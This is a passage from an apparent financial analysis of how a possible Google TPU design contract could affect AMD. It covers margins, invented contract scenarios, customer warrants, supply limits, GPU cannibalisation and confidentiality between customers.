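| Marvell | has SerDes and die-to-die links | possible under its agreement | agreed for chips around the TPU | agreed, with no minimum order |
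| Intel | could offer x86 cores | could offer an x86 die | shared with Google on IPUs | IPUs, but no known TPU |
| AMD | has licensed CPU cores to others | its best fit, but no known contract | no known case for a customer's accelerator | no known case for a customer's accelerator |

Marvell's warrant may also have made it harder to compete for this work. At a Marvell share price of $300, a rival would have to charge about 4.5% less or offer its own shares to Google to match the warrant. AMD has already given warrants to its largest GPU customers, so it would know how to make such an offer.

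## What a Google contract could add to AMD's revenue and profit

Google could pay AMD from tens of millions of dollars a year in license fees to several billion a year for finished chips. Neither company has confirmed a contract, so any estimate relies on assumed prices and volumes. Under most reasonable assumptions, a CPU chiplet would barely change AMD's revenue or profit. Finished TPUs would add noticeably to AMD's profit but lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products.

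### How Google would pay AMD

The first payments on a custom chip are usually for non-recurring engineering (NRE), the one-time cost of designing it, including engineers' time, design software, masks and test chips. A customer typically pays in installments as the designer reaches milestones such as tape-out and working samples. If Google paid only part of the cost, AMD would have to recover the rest through the price of the chips. AMD would lose that money if Google canceled the project or ordered too few chips.

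If AMD licensed a CPU core to Google, it could charge an up-front fee, a royalty on each chip, or both. Almost all of this would be gross profit because AMD would have nothing to manufacture. But the amounts would be small. For example, a hypothetical royalty of $50 on each of 500,000 packages a year would bring in $25 million annually, less than 0.1% of AMD's current revenue.

Google would pay per unit for a chiplet or a finished TPU, and the contract would have to specify who pays for defective dies. Suppose a chiplet sells for $1,000 and costs AMD $400 when 80% of the dies work. If only 64% work, the cost rises to $500 and AMD's gross margin falls from 60% to 50%. Google could take over this risk by paying for each wafer instead of each working die.

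The price AMD charges for a finished TPU also depends on who buys the HBM. AMD could buy it and include it in the price, or Google could buy it and have it delivered to the packaging plant. Suppose AMD sells a TPU for $10,000, including $4,000 of HBM resold at cost, and makes a gross profit of $3,500, a 35% margin. If Google buys the HBM instead, AMD's revenue per TPU falls to $6,000 and its gross margin rises to 58%, but its gross profit is still $3,500.

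Whoever buys the HBM also bears the risk that its price will rise. According to 东方财富网, AMD's management acknowledged in November that the rising cost of HBM and other components was reducing profits. At the Barclays conference, Ramsay said that AMD's accounts would not include the cables, power supplies and other parts of a Helios rack that AMD doesn't make. AMD might want similar terms for the HBM in a TPU, unless Google hired it partly for its access to memory.

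### Why a lower margin can mean more profit

A company's gross margin falls when it adds sales at a below-average margin, but its gross profit still rises as long as the new products sell for more than they cost to make. The extra sales are worthwhile if the added gross profit covers the additional engineering and other operating costs.

Broadcom is the best example among Google's partners. Its gross profit grew by about 79% over the year to August 2026, even though its gross margin fell by three percentage points. Research and development spending rose far more slowly, so most of the increase in gross profit remained after covering it.

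AMD doesn't publish the margin on its console chips, but its accounts give some indication of it. According to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, about 4% of its revenue came from custom products and development services for which it records revenue as the work proceeds, down from 12% a year earlier. Over the same year, its adjusted gross margin, which excludes costs such as share-based pay and the gradual write-down of past acquisitions, rose from 43% to 56%. AMD (2026) reported that the earlier quarter included $800 million of charges related to US export controls. Without them, that quarter's margin would have been about 54%, so the underlying rise was about two and a half percentage points.

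If the decline in custom work explained all of that rise, the custom products would have had a gross margin of about 26%. The figure is rough because AMD's mix of other products also changed and the percentages are rounded, but it suggests that console chips earn much less per dollar of sales than AMD's other products.

AMD has accepted lower margins on its AI chips as well. In December 2025, Hu said GPU margins were slightly below the company average and that AMD's priority was to gain market share and increase total gross profit in dollars. She expected GPU margins to improve as volumes grew, and gave 55–58% as the long-term margin range for the whole company.

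Investors don't always share this priority. In August 2026, AMD forecast an adjusted gross margin of 56% for the third quarter, unchanged from the second. J.P. Morgan analyst Harlan Sur wrote that this was slightly below investors' expectations, according to Morningstar's *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling*. If a steady margin can disappoint investors, AMD would have to explain a lower one carefully, even if the contract that lowered it was profitable.

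### AMD's starting point

AMD's revenue grew in every quarter of 2026, almost entirely because of its data center business. Gaming revenue, which includes console chips, stayed far below its 2025 peak.

| 2026 quarter | Revenue | Data center revenue | Gaming revenue | Adjusted gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.3 billion | $5.8 billion | $720 million | 55% |
| Second | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | $779 million | 56% |
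| Third | $13.4 billion | $8.5 billion | $773 million | 56% |
| Fourth (forecast) | about $17 billion | not given | not given | about 55% |

AMD's data center business earned an operating profit of $2.9 billion in the third quarter, or 34% of its revenue, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026). A TPU with a gross margin of 35% could hardly match that operating margin, because AMD would still have to pay engineering and other operating costs.

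For the fourth quarter, AMD expects its data center AI revenue to exceed its server CPU revenue for the first time, 东方财富网 reports. Its gross margin would fall by about one percentage point from the third quarter, but its gross profit would rise by about 25%, from $7.5 billion to $9.4 billion. A contract for finished TPUs would involve the same trade-off between a lower gross margin and a higher gross profit.

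AMD also forecast in November that its revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027, over twice its long-term target. It expects server CPU revenue to double and data center AI revenue to grow even faster. AMD (2026) reports revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, and the four quarters in the table add up to about $52 billion. Growing 80% from there would bring 2027 revenue to about $94 billion. Supply is the main obstacle, because AMD says demand exceeds the wafers, HBM and packaging it can get.

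#### What console chips show about relying on one customer

AMD's gaming revenue doubled from about $650 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $1.3 billion in the third. A year later, it had fallen by 40%, mostly because of the console cycle, though graphics cards also contributed. Su said higher component costs had made the cards more expensive, HotHardware reported in August.

AMD can do little about a fall like this because Sony and Microsoft decide when to launch a console, what to charge for it and how many chips to order. AMD could at least predict a decline, and earlier in 2026 it told investors to expect gaming revenue to fall by 20% in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year but gaming revenue plunged* (2026).

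Income from a TPU would follow Google's product cycle in the same way, but that cycle is much shorter than a console's. Older TPUs stay in use, but new orders move to the latest generation. AMD might have only two or three years of strong sales from one design, and would then have to compete with Broadcom and MediaTek for the next one.

### Two invented contracts

The two examples below compare the job AMD is best suited to, a CPU chiplet, with the largest job it could get, delivering finished TPUs. Both start from annual revenue of $68 billion, which is four times AMD's fourth-quarter forecast, and a gross margin of 55%. The prices, volumes and margins for the Google contract are invented.

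| | No contract | CPU chiplet | Finished TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages a year | none | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Price of AMD's part | none | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Gross margin on the contract | none | 60% | 35% |
| Added revenue | none | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Added gross profit | none | $0.3 billion | $1.75 billion |
| AMD's total revenue | $68 billion | $68.5 billion | $73 billion |
| AMD's total gross profit | $37.4 billion | $37.7 billion | $39.15 billion |
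| AMD's gross margin | 55% | about 55% | about 53.6% |

The chiplet would add less than 1% to both AMD's revenue and its gross profit, while the finished TPU would add 7% to revenue and almost 5% to gross profit. The finished TPU would also lower AMD's gross margin below its long-term range of 55–58%, though AMD could avoid this if Google bought the HBM. With $4,000 of HBM per package excluded from AMD's sales and costs, the contract would bring in $3 billion of revenue and the same $1.75 billion of gross profit, leaving AMD's overall gross margin at about 55.1%.

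AMD's existing products provide a rough check on the invented prices. S&P Global (2026) put AMD's average prices in the second quarter at roughly $18,000 for a data center GPU and $1,500 for a server CPU. A CPU chiplet is only part of a server processor, so $1,000 is probably too high for one unless it has many cores. A finished TPU could well sell for less than an Instinct GPU, because Google would supply the architecture and negotiate on price. S&P Global also counted 159,000 data center GPUs in the quarter, or about 640,000 a year. An order for 500,000 TPUs would equal nearly 80% of that annual volume.

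At AMD's 13% adjusted tax rate and about 1.66 billion shares, the finished TPU would add about $0.92 a year to earnings per share, and the chiplet about $0.16. These figures exclude any extra operating costs. AMD's adjusted earnings were $2.09 a share in the third quarter alone, and in February Hu repeated a target of more than $20 a year within three to five years. Even the larger contract would provide less than 5% of that target.

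The contract would also be smaller relative to AMD's revenue by the time it began. AMD's forecast for 2027 implies revenue of $94 billion. The finished TPU would add 5% to that instead of 7%, and AMD's gross margin would fall to about 54.0%. The calculation leaves out any sales of AMD's own GPUs that the TPU might replace.

#### Changing the volume, the price and the design cost

AMD would probably record engineering that Google didn't pay for as research and development, which would reduce operating profit but not gross margin. The next table subtracts invented design costs of $100 million for the chiplet and $500 million for the finished TPU. It charges the full amount against one year of sales, which is pessimistic because a design would probably sell for longer. The cost of making each unit stays at $400 for the chiplet and $6,500 for the TPU.

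| | CPU chiplet | Finished TPU |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 packages | $200 million | $1.25 billion |
| 100,000 packages | loss of $40 million | loss of $150 million |
| 1 million packages | $500 million | $3 billion |
| 500,000 packages, price 10% lower | $150 million | $750 million |
| 500,000 packages, price 20% higher | $300 million | $2.25 billion |

A 10% discount would reduce AMD's profit after design costs by a quarter on the chiplet and by 40% on the finished TPU, because AMD keeps a smaller share of the TPU's price. Google negotiates with several partners, so a discount of this size is plausible.

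AMD would break even at about 167,000 chiplets or 143,000 finished TPUs, but it would risk five times as much money on the finished TPU. It could lower the chiplet's break-even point by reusing an EPYC CPU die, if the die's connections suited Google's package. It could also ask Google for a minimum order or a cancellation fee. But Marvell mentions no minimum order in its filing, and AMD has less experience with custom chips, so it would be in a weaker position to demand one.

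A contract for finished chips would also tie up cash, because AMD would have to pay for wafers and perhaps HBM months before Google paid for the chips. AMD would spend $3.25 billion a year on making the TPUs, so holding three months of stock would tie up about $800 million. AMD can afford this, as S&P Global put its free cash flow at $1.6 billion in the second quarter, but it is already building up stock for its own products. Its inventories rose from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion at the end of the third quarter.

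### The warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta

AMD has given two major GPU customers warrants to buy up to 160 million of its shares each. OpenAI received its warrant in October 2025, with an exercise price of $0.01 per share. Meta received its warrant in February 2026, at the same price according to Boardroom Alpha, which follows company filings.

Each customer has to buy Instinct GPUs to earn its shares. The first installment of OpenAI's warrant vests once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, according to AMD's filing, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last installment. OpenAI has to meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant. Any shares it hasn't earned by October 5, 2030, are canceled.

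Meta's terms are similar. Its AMD shares vest as its purchases grow from one gigawatt to six, and the final installment requires an AMD share price of $600. Meta must also meet technical and commercial milestones. Meta and OpenAI each firmly committed to buy only the first gigawatt.

#### What the warrants cost

If OpenAI and Meta both earned all the shares under their warrants, AMD would issue 320 million new shares. AMD had about 1,632 million shares in July 2026, so the two customers would together own about 16% of the enlarged company if they kept their shares. At $600 a share, each warrant would be worth $96 billion.

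On the February call about the Meta agreement, Vivek Arya of Bank of America valued the stock Meta could receive at roughly $30 billion and the net income AMD would earn in return at $30 billion to $35 billion. He called it "an even swap" and asked why a good product needed such an incentive. Su replied that the agreement would increase AMD's earnings per share and that its benefits went beyond this one customer, because Meta's large-scale use would improve AMD's software and future products. She also argued that Meta would receive all of its shares only if AMD's other shareholders had done very well.

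Su's last point is fair, but the shares would still cost existing shareholders something. Other products could cause much of the rise in AMD's share price, and existing shareholders would give up part of that gain too. Her reply was also incomplete on earnings, because Hu had specified that the agreement would increase adjusted earnings per share, which leaves out some of the warrant's effect on the accounts.

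When a supplier gives shares to a customer, it generally subtracts their value from the revenue on the sales that earn the customer those shares. If the supplier has to record a warrant as a liability, it must also revalue the warrant every quarter. When the supplier's share price rises, the liability grows and the supplier records a loss.

In the third quarter, AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of its customer warrant liabilities. This was apparently a loss, because net income grew only 6% from the previous quarter while operating income grew 42%. AMD's second-quarter results listed no such item, and AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. The revaluation uses no cash, and AMD excludes it from adjusted profit. However, each new share issued under the warrants reduces existing shareholders' part of future earnings.

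### What a warrant for Google would cost

Google could reasonably ask for shares, since Marvell gave it a warrant and AMD has given two warrants to other customers. In February, Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether the Meta agreement would lead Amazon or others to demand the same. Su answered that few customers buy on this scale and that AMD wasn't trying to repeat the arrangement elsewhere.

A copy of OpenAI's warrant would make no sense for either invented TPU contract. Over five years, AMD would earn $8.75 billion of gross profit on the finished TPU, or $1.5 billion on the chiplet. Five years is optimistic, because AMD would have to keep winning work on later generations. The next table compares three warrants, each with an exercise price of $0.01, with the profit on the finished TPU, using an invented AMD share price of $500.

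| Warrant for Google | Cost at $500 a share | Compared with five years' gross profit on finished TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million shares, as for OpenAI | $80 billion | about nine times as much |
| 10 million shares | $5 billion | 57% |
| 2.25 million shares | $1.1 billion | 13% |

The smallest warrant is the most realistic. It would be equivalent to a 4.5% discount on $25 billion of purchases, about the same as Google would get from Marvell's warrant at a Marvell share price of $300. It would dilute AMD's existing shareholders by only about 0.14%. On the chiplet, the same discount would cost AMD about $110 million over five years, or 7.5% of the chiplet's gross profit.

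AMD could reduce the cost further by setting the exercise price close to the market price, as Marvell did. For example, with 10 million shares at an exercise price of $500, the cost would be zero if the market price stayed at $500 and $2 billion if it reached $700.

A price cut might suit AMD better than a warrant. A warrant gives away more value as AMD's share price rises, even if the rise has nothing to do with Google, while a discount on chips has a known limit. A warrant's main advantage is that it can encourage a customer to keep buying for several years. AMD had a stronger reason to offer warrants to OpenAI and Meta, because their orders could also persuade other companies to buy Instinct GPUs, while orders for a TPU would not benefit AMD's GPU software.

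### When the revenue could begin

AMD would probably begin selling its part of a tenth-generation TPU in late 2028 or 2029, if Google keeps to its recent pace of one generation a year. AMD planned to ship Meta's custom GPU within a year of announcing it, but a TPU would take longer because it would need new dies.

AMD might record some TPU revenue before Google received the chips. Under accounting rules, a supplier can book revenue while it is still making a product if only one customer can use the product and that customer has to pay for the work done so far. AMD already does this for some of its custom products. Since a wafer takes months to make, the revenue could appear about a quarter before the deliveries.

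Engineering fees could arrive much earlier, perhaps in 2026 or 2027, but AMD's accounts showed no sign of a large one by mid-2026. On June 27, AMD had $222 million of revenue still to come from contracts originally expected to last more than a year, including development work, licenses and products. It expected to record $144 million of that within 12 months. These totals cover all of AMD's customers, so AMD probably had not signed a contract by then for Google to pay it several hundred million dollars to design a TPU.

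Google could have signed after June, or AMD could be doing early work at its own expense, hoping to win the order. A contract that paid AMD only for finished chips might not appear in the $222 million either, until Google placed firm orders. But if Google agrees to pay for a large part of the design, that figure should rise sharply in a later filing, possibly a year or more before anyone can buy the chip.

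## How designing TPUs would affect AMD's own GPU business

A TPU contract could reduce AMD's sales of its own Instinct GPUs, and the profit estimates above don't include those losses. Google rents TPUs through its cloud and sells some outright, often to companies that AMD also wants as customers. A TPU that AMD helped make could therefore replace an Instinct GPU. The contract could also use wafers and memory that AMD needs for its GPUs, and take up its engineers' time.

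### Customers who buy both

Of the five early Helios customers that Kovar lists, all except Microsoft are also TPU customers, by SemiAnalysis's account.

Anthropic is the clearest example. Ibarra and colleagues report that it is buying about 400,000 of its first million or so TPUs and renting the rest through Google's cloud, and they expect it to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Wccftech's *AMD’s Instinct MI450 Reportedly Secures A Major AI Customer* quotes a statement that Anthropic expects its next TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom to start arriving in 2027.

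In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs in Helios racks, starting in the first half of 2027. Anthropic was already using AMD's older MI355X. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. BTW Media argues that the deal gives both companies options more than it settles a sale, and notes that they disclosed no firm minimum purchase.

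Anthropic will therefore add TPUs and AMD GPUs in the same year. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that using a range of hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware". As long as Anthropic is short of computing power, it will probably take whatever both suppliers can deliver, and its TPU orders will take few sales from AMD. If supply catches up with demand, Anthropic will be able to choose between them, and AMD's second gigawatt would be one of the easier things to cut.

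Switching between AI chips is also getting easier. Su said on the November call, according to 东方财富网's translation, that one Anthropic engineer working with Claude got the company's latest model running on a rack of MI355X GPUs in a weekend. AMD benefits when customers can leave Nvidia that quickly, but they can probably move their models to TPUs almost as fast.

### Bernstein's warning

The brokerage Bernstein has warned that the TPU's success could weaken AMD's position as the second supplier after Nvidia. It also saw a risk to AMD's long-term targets and its ties with OpenAI. AllMind AI's *Google's TPU success raises questions for AMD stock, says Bernstein* summarizes Bernstein's note, which probably dates from late 2025, since it describes Google's talks with Meta about TPUs as ongoing.

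Large buyers want an alternative to Nvidia so that they can get more chips and bargain over the price. AMD was the obvious choice while Google kept its TPUs mostly to itself. Now that Google sells TPUs to outsiders, it competes with AMD to be that alternative.

Tests that SemiAnalysis published in September 2026 support the warning on price. Ibarra and colleagues ran the Qwen3.5 model on Google's Ironwood TPU and on two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and B300. When each user received 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a million tokens cost about $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. AMD also competes with Nvidia on cost, so a cheap TPU weakens one of AMD's main selling points.

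However, the tests did not include an AMD GPU, and they used an 8-bit number format that suited Ironwood. Nvidia's chips still led when they used a 4-bit format, at some loss of quality. Nvidia's GB300 rack was about 30% better value over part of the range when it used a serving method that Google had not yet fully optimized for outside customers.

Google is also improving the TPU's software for outside developers. A new system called TorchTPU lets them run models on TPUs from PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, without first translating the models into Google's own framework. Ibarra and colleagues expect TorchTPU to mature quickly because Google has a strong culture of software quality. They think AMD is still learning to put testing first. If they are right, AMD's GPUs could lose much of their advantage over TPUs in ease of programming.

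AMD's recent orders are the best evidence against Bernstein's warning. Meta and Anthropic ordered gigawatts of AMD GPUs in 2026, even though both could also get TPUs. AMD expects its data center AI revenue to more than double in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026). The market evidently has room for a third supplier while chips are scarce.

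But AMD had to offer these customers more than chips. It gave OpenAI and Meta warrants for its shares, whereas it is investing in Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware points out. These deals suggest that AMD's bargaining position is weaker than the size of its orders implies, roughly as Bernstein would have predicted.

### How AMD's view of custom chips has changed

In December 2025, AMD planned to pursue programmable GPUs and leave fully custom chips mostly to other companies. Fully custom chips made up 20–25% of a market above $1 trillion, and programmable GPUs made up the rest. Ramsay also saw "semi-custom opportunities in between", which AMD presumably counted in the GPU share.

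The moderator at the Barclays conference asked whether Google's success with outside customers would cut into AMD's market. Ramsay advised investors not to overreact to the day's news. He said that Google's recently released Gemini 3 was an excellent model, but that a better one would follow within a month or two and would more likely have been trained on GPUs.

A week earlier, Tim Arcuri of UBS had asked Su whether AMD would build an ASIC for a customer. In the discussion, which AMD (2025) published as *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference*, Su said AMD had a semi-custom business and added, "I don't call that an ASIC business." She described an ASIC company as one that makes any chip a customer asks for, which was "not necessarily where we shine". She said AMD does best when it combines its own intellectual property with the customer's. She expected GPUs to remain the significant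 majority of the accelerator market for about five years, because developers want the freedom to try new algorithms.

AMD has since moved closer to specialized chips. At Barclays, Ramsay said AMD wasn't making a separate chip for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, because it wasn't convinced that the balance between prefill and text generation had settled enough to justify dedicated hardware. AMD handled the split in software instead. Two months later, it announced the custom GPU for Meta, and in August it agreed to buy Taalas, whose chips can each run only one model.

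AMD's public statements have also put more emphasis on custom chips, though they have changed less than its actions. In June 2026, AMD's Hu told investors that customers were deciding which kind of chip to use for each job, and that demand was rising for GPUs, CPUs and ASICs. 东方财富网's summary of the November call lists AMD's two main sources of competition as other GPU makers and customers' own ASICs. According to the summary, customers weigh deployment cost, flexibility and how soon they can use the chips.

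*AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AMD has also raised its market forecast, and now expects the accelerator market to reach about $1.4 trillion in 2030. If custom chips still make up 20–25% of that market, they will be worth $280 billion to $350 billion a year. This range isn't quite comparable with the December estimate, because AMD's earlier total also included CPUs and networking. AMD also has an incentive to give a low estimate for custom chips, because it mainly sells GPUs, which compete with them.

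Designing a TPU would be consistent with this forecast. A company that expects custom chips to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars can reasonably try to earn some of that revenue, and Su had listed "the possibility of doing ASICs" among the things that matter in the data center market.

Whether a TPU project would fit her description of AMD's strengths depends on AMD's role. Making a CPU die for Google's package would combine AMD's technology with a customer's, as she described. Laying out Google's logic and delivering the finished chip, with little of AMD's own technology inside, would be much closer to the ASIC business she said AMD didn't have. Even the CPU die would reverse AMD's usual approach to semi-custom AI chips, because AMD would be fitting one part into Google's platform rather than arranging its own parts on its own platform, as it did for Meta.

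Either job would make AMD's sales pitch a little awkward, because AMD tells customers that TPUs are less flexible than its GPUs. Customers might ask why AMD was helping to build one.

### What a package slot could earn

AMD's supply shortage worsens the conflict. In June, Hu said of server CPUs that "every supply we can get, we can provide to our customers". Hu also said that OpenAI and Meta both wanted more GPUs in 2027 than AMD had planned for. Demand still exceeded supply in November. While supply is short, any wafers, HBM or advanced packaging that AMD used for a TPU would be unavailable for its own products.

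A package slot here means everything AMD needs to finish one more accelerator. Suppose AMD can use a slot for either a GPU that sells for $25,000 at a 50% gross margin or a TPU that sells for $10,000 at a 35% gross margin. These figures are invented. The GPU would earn AMD $12,500 of gross profit and the TPU $3,500, so AMD would give up $9,000 each time it chose the TPU.

The table applies the same figures to 100,000 slots. In the last two rows, Google supplies its own wafers, packaging and HBM for the TPUs, so AMD can use all its slots for GPUs.

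| | GPUs sold | TPUs sold | AMD's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD uses its slots for GPUs | 100,000 | none | $1.25 billion |
| AMD uses its slots for TPUs | none | 100,000 | $350 million |
| Google brings its own supplies, AMD earns $3,500 per TPU | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Google brings its own supplies, AMD earns $1,000 per TPU | 100,000 | 100,000 | $1.35 billion |

The TPU order would cost AMD $900 million in the second row but add $350 million in the third. If Google brought the supplies, it would probably pay AMD less per TPU, because AMD would do less and take less risk. But AMD would still gain at $1,000 per TPU, as long as its extra engineering and other costs came to less than $100 million.

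TPUs would displace AMD's GPUs unless Google supplied whichever input limited AMD's output. If that input were advanced packaging, for example, and Google supplied only the HBM, each TPU would still use packaging that AMD could have used for GPUs. A TPU might need fewer supplies than a GPU, but AMD would have to make about 3.6 TPUs from one GPU's worth of supplies to earn the same profit.

If Google moved a TPU order from Broadcom to AMD, TSMC might let the manufacturing capacity move with it. Broadcom now orders the wafers for most TPUs, and a new partner would normally have to ask TSMC for more. But Ramsay said in June that TSMC looks two or three levels deep into its customers' own customers to see where demand comes from, so it would probably recognize the order as the same demand from Google.

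A tenth-generation TPU probably wouldn't need supplies until 2028 or later, and the shortage may be over by then. AMD was already discussing 2028 wafers with TSMC in June, and Hu said AMD had approached suppliers a year or two before the MI450 went into production. AMD would therefore have to commit to supplies for the TPU before it knew how many GPUs it could sell. With the invented figures, it should keep a slot for a GPU if it sees at least a 28% chance of selling one, because 28% of $12,500 is $3,500. If AMD expected the slot to otherwise go unused, the TPU would be worth making even though it is less profitable.

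A CPU chiplet would avoid most of this problem. AMD would not have to provide HBM, and Google or its main partner could arrange the final packaging. AMD would still need wafers for the chiplet, though, and it could otherwise use them for EPYC processors, which are also in short supply.

### Engineers, secrets and trust

Su said AMD had 25,000 engineers in December 2025. Arcuri asked her whether competing with Intel, Nvidia and custom chips at once was forcing AMD to neglect some areas. She answered that AMD's engineers develop basic technologies it can use across its whole range. A CPU chiplet for Google would benefit from this shared work, because AMD develops the cores for EPYC anyway. The physical design of Google's own logic would benefit much less, and AMD couldn't reuse the result in its other products.

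Taking engineers away from the Instinct GPUs could easily cost AMD more than Google paid. At the hypothetical profit of $12,500 each, the GPUs that S&P Global counted in the second quarter of 2026 would earn about $2 billion, more than the hypothetical contract for finished TPUs would earn in a year. If the work for Google delayed a new GPU by three months, AMD could therefore lose as much as it earned from the TPU in a year, though sales of the older GPU would reduce the loss.

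#### Keeping customers' plans apart

A partner that does the physical design of a TPU sees the whole chip years before its competitors do. It learns how much memory Google wants, how the chips will connect and roughly how many Google expects to need. This information would help a company plan its own accelerators.

AMD also knows a lot about the plans of Google's rivals. Ramsay said at Barclays that senior engineers from AMD and OpenAI had been meeting weekly 18 to 24 months earlier, and that OpenAI had influenced the GPU's design. AMD says the two companies' engineers work side by side on Helios, debugging and sharing data. Google and OpenAI would each want assurance that its plans wouldn't reach the other through AMD.

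As part of the July agreement, AMD said it would adopt Anthropic's Claude broadly across its engineering and product development teams. Anthropic competes with Google in AI models and buys its TPUs, so a TPU contract might have to specify whether AMD's engineers could use Claude on Google's design files.

AMD could assign separate teams to Google and restrict access to the TPU's design files. It has made console chips for Sony and Microsoft, two direct competitors, since 2013, which suggests that it can do this well. But neither of them competes with AMD in selling processors, whereas Google would have to trust AMD not to use the TPU's design to improve its own Instinct GPUs. Separate teams would help less with this, because the executives who decide what the next Instinct GPU should look like would probably also have to approve the TPU's staff, supplies and schedule.

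The risk would be much smaller if AMD supplied only a CPU chiplet. Google would have to tell AMD how the die connects to the package, how much power it may use and how software will divide work between the processors. But Google could keep most details of the matrix units and the network to itself.

#### Who comes first in a shortage

Google would also have reason to worry about AMD's priorities. If AMD earns three or four times as much from a GPU as from a TPU, it has a strong incentive to finish its GPUs first whenever supplies are short. Google could ask for reserved capacity and penalties for late delivery. It could also bring its own supplies, which would protect AMD's GPU profits.

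### How Broadcom and Nvidia avoid the conflict

Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek don't sell data center GPUs, so they lose no GPU sales when a customer chooses a TPU. None of the design partners Google has reportedly worked with on TPUs has a business that the chips threaten as directly as they threaten AMD's Instinct GPUs.

Broadcom, however, has the same problem with confidential designs as AMD, since it works on custom accelerators for six customers and supplies both Google and OpenAI. Google still signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom, so it seems willing to share a design partner with its rivals, but it has not yet shown that it would accept one that sells a competing accelerator.

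Nvidia, which sells more GPUs than AMD, also earns money from other companies' custom chips. Through a program called NVLink Fusion, it licenses NVLink, the high-speed connection between its own chips, for other companies to build into theirs. Nvidia doesn't have to design the rest of the chip or find wafers for it, and the customer becomes more dependent on Nvidia's technology. The moderator at Barclays mentioned that Amazon was using NVLink Fusion for at least some versions of Trainium 4, a custom AI accelerator.

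AMD has chosen a more open approach with UALink, a standard based on AMD's own protocol. Ramsay said that customers could send the traffic over native UALink chips or over Ethernet. This may attract customers who don't want to depend on one supplier, but it probably gives AMD less control and income than NVLink gives Nvidia. Google needs neither technology, because it has its own.

### What AMD could gain

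AMD's easiest way to make money from custom accelerators is to sell the host CPUs that work with them. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD's EPYC processors for its first custom chips. If OpenAI moves some work from Instinct GPUs to its custom chips, AMD loses GPU sales but still sells the host CPUs. AMD also supplies host CPUs for Google's TPU 8tx.

Custom accelerators are also a good market for EPYC because their makers often need to buy a host CPU. Ramsay said in June that AMD would supply the host CPUs for its Helios racks and that Nvidia would basically do the same for its racks. That leaves other companies' accelerators, which he called "a bunch of different XPU programs", as the part of the market where AMD can win new customers. Su said in November that AMD's recent host CPU wins would reach volume gradually over the coming quarters.

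But the host CPU brings in far less than a GPU. Suppose AMD sells one for $1,500, close to its average server CPU price, at a hypothetical gross margin of 60%, and each CPU serves two accelerators. AMD earns $450 of gross profit on the CPU per accelerator, so it would need about 28 custom accelerators to replace the $12,500 of gross profit from one lost GPU. A fast host CPU may well cost more than average, but even at three times the price, AMD would need about nine accelerators.

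Designing part of a TPU could bring AMD more income, much of it from accelerators that AMD could not have replaced with its own. Google uses TPUs to train and run its Gemini models, and Su did not name Google among the early Helios customers. If AMD turned the work down, Broadcom, MediaTek or another company would presumably build the tenth generation. AMD would lose GPU sales to those TPUs either way, so it should count against the contract only the additional sales lost because of its own contribution. For example, a customer might choose a TPU over Instinct because AMD's CPU cores had made the TPU better.

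With the invented figures, and enough supplies for both chips, AMD would gain from making finished TPUs as long as its contribution caused it to lose fewer than 28 GPU sales per 100 TPUs. For the CPU chiplet, which would earn AMD only $600 per package, the limit is about five. The chiplet is AMD's most plausible job, but it leaves the least room for lost GPU sales. However, Google has other possible sources for a CPU die, so AMD might save very few of those sales by refusing the work.

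A TPU contract would also give AMD some protection if custom chips grew faster than it expects. Suppose they took 35% of a $1.4 trillion accelerator market instead of 25%. GPU sales would be $140 billion lower, and if AMD had 10% of those sales, it would lose $14 billion of revenue. The hypothetical contract for finished TPUs would replace $5 billion of that revenue, but only about a quarter of the lost gross profit if the GPUs had a 50% gross margin. AMD would need several such contracts to make up the difference, and later ones would be easier to win once it had delivered a TPU.
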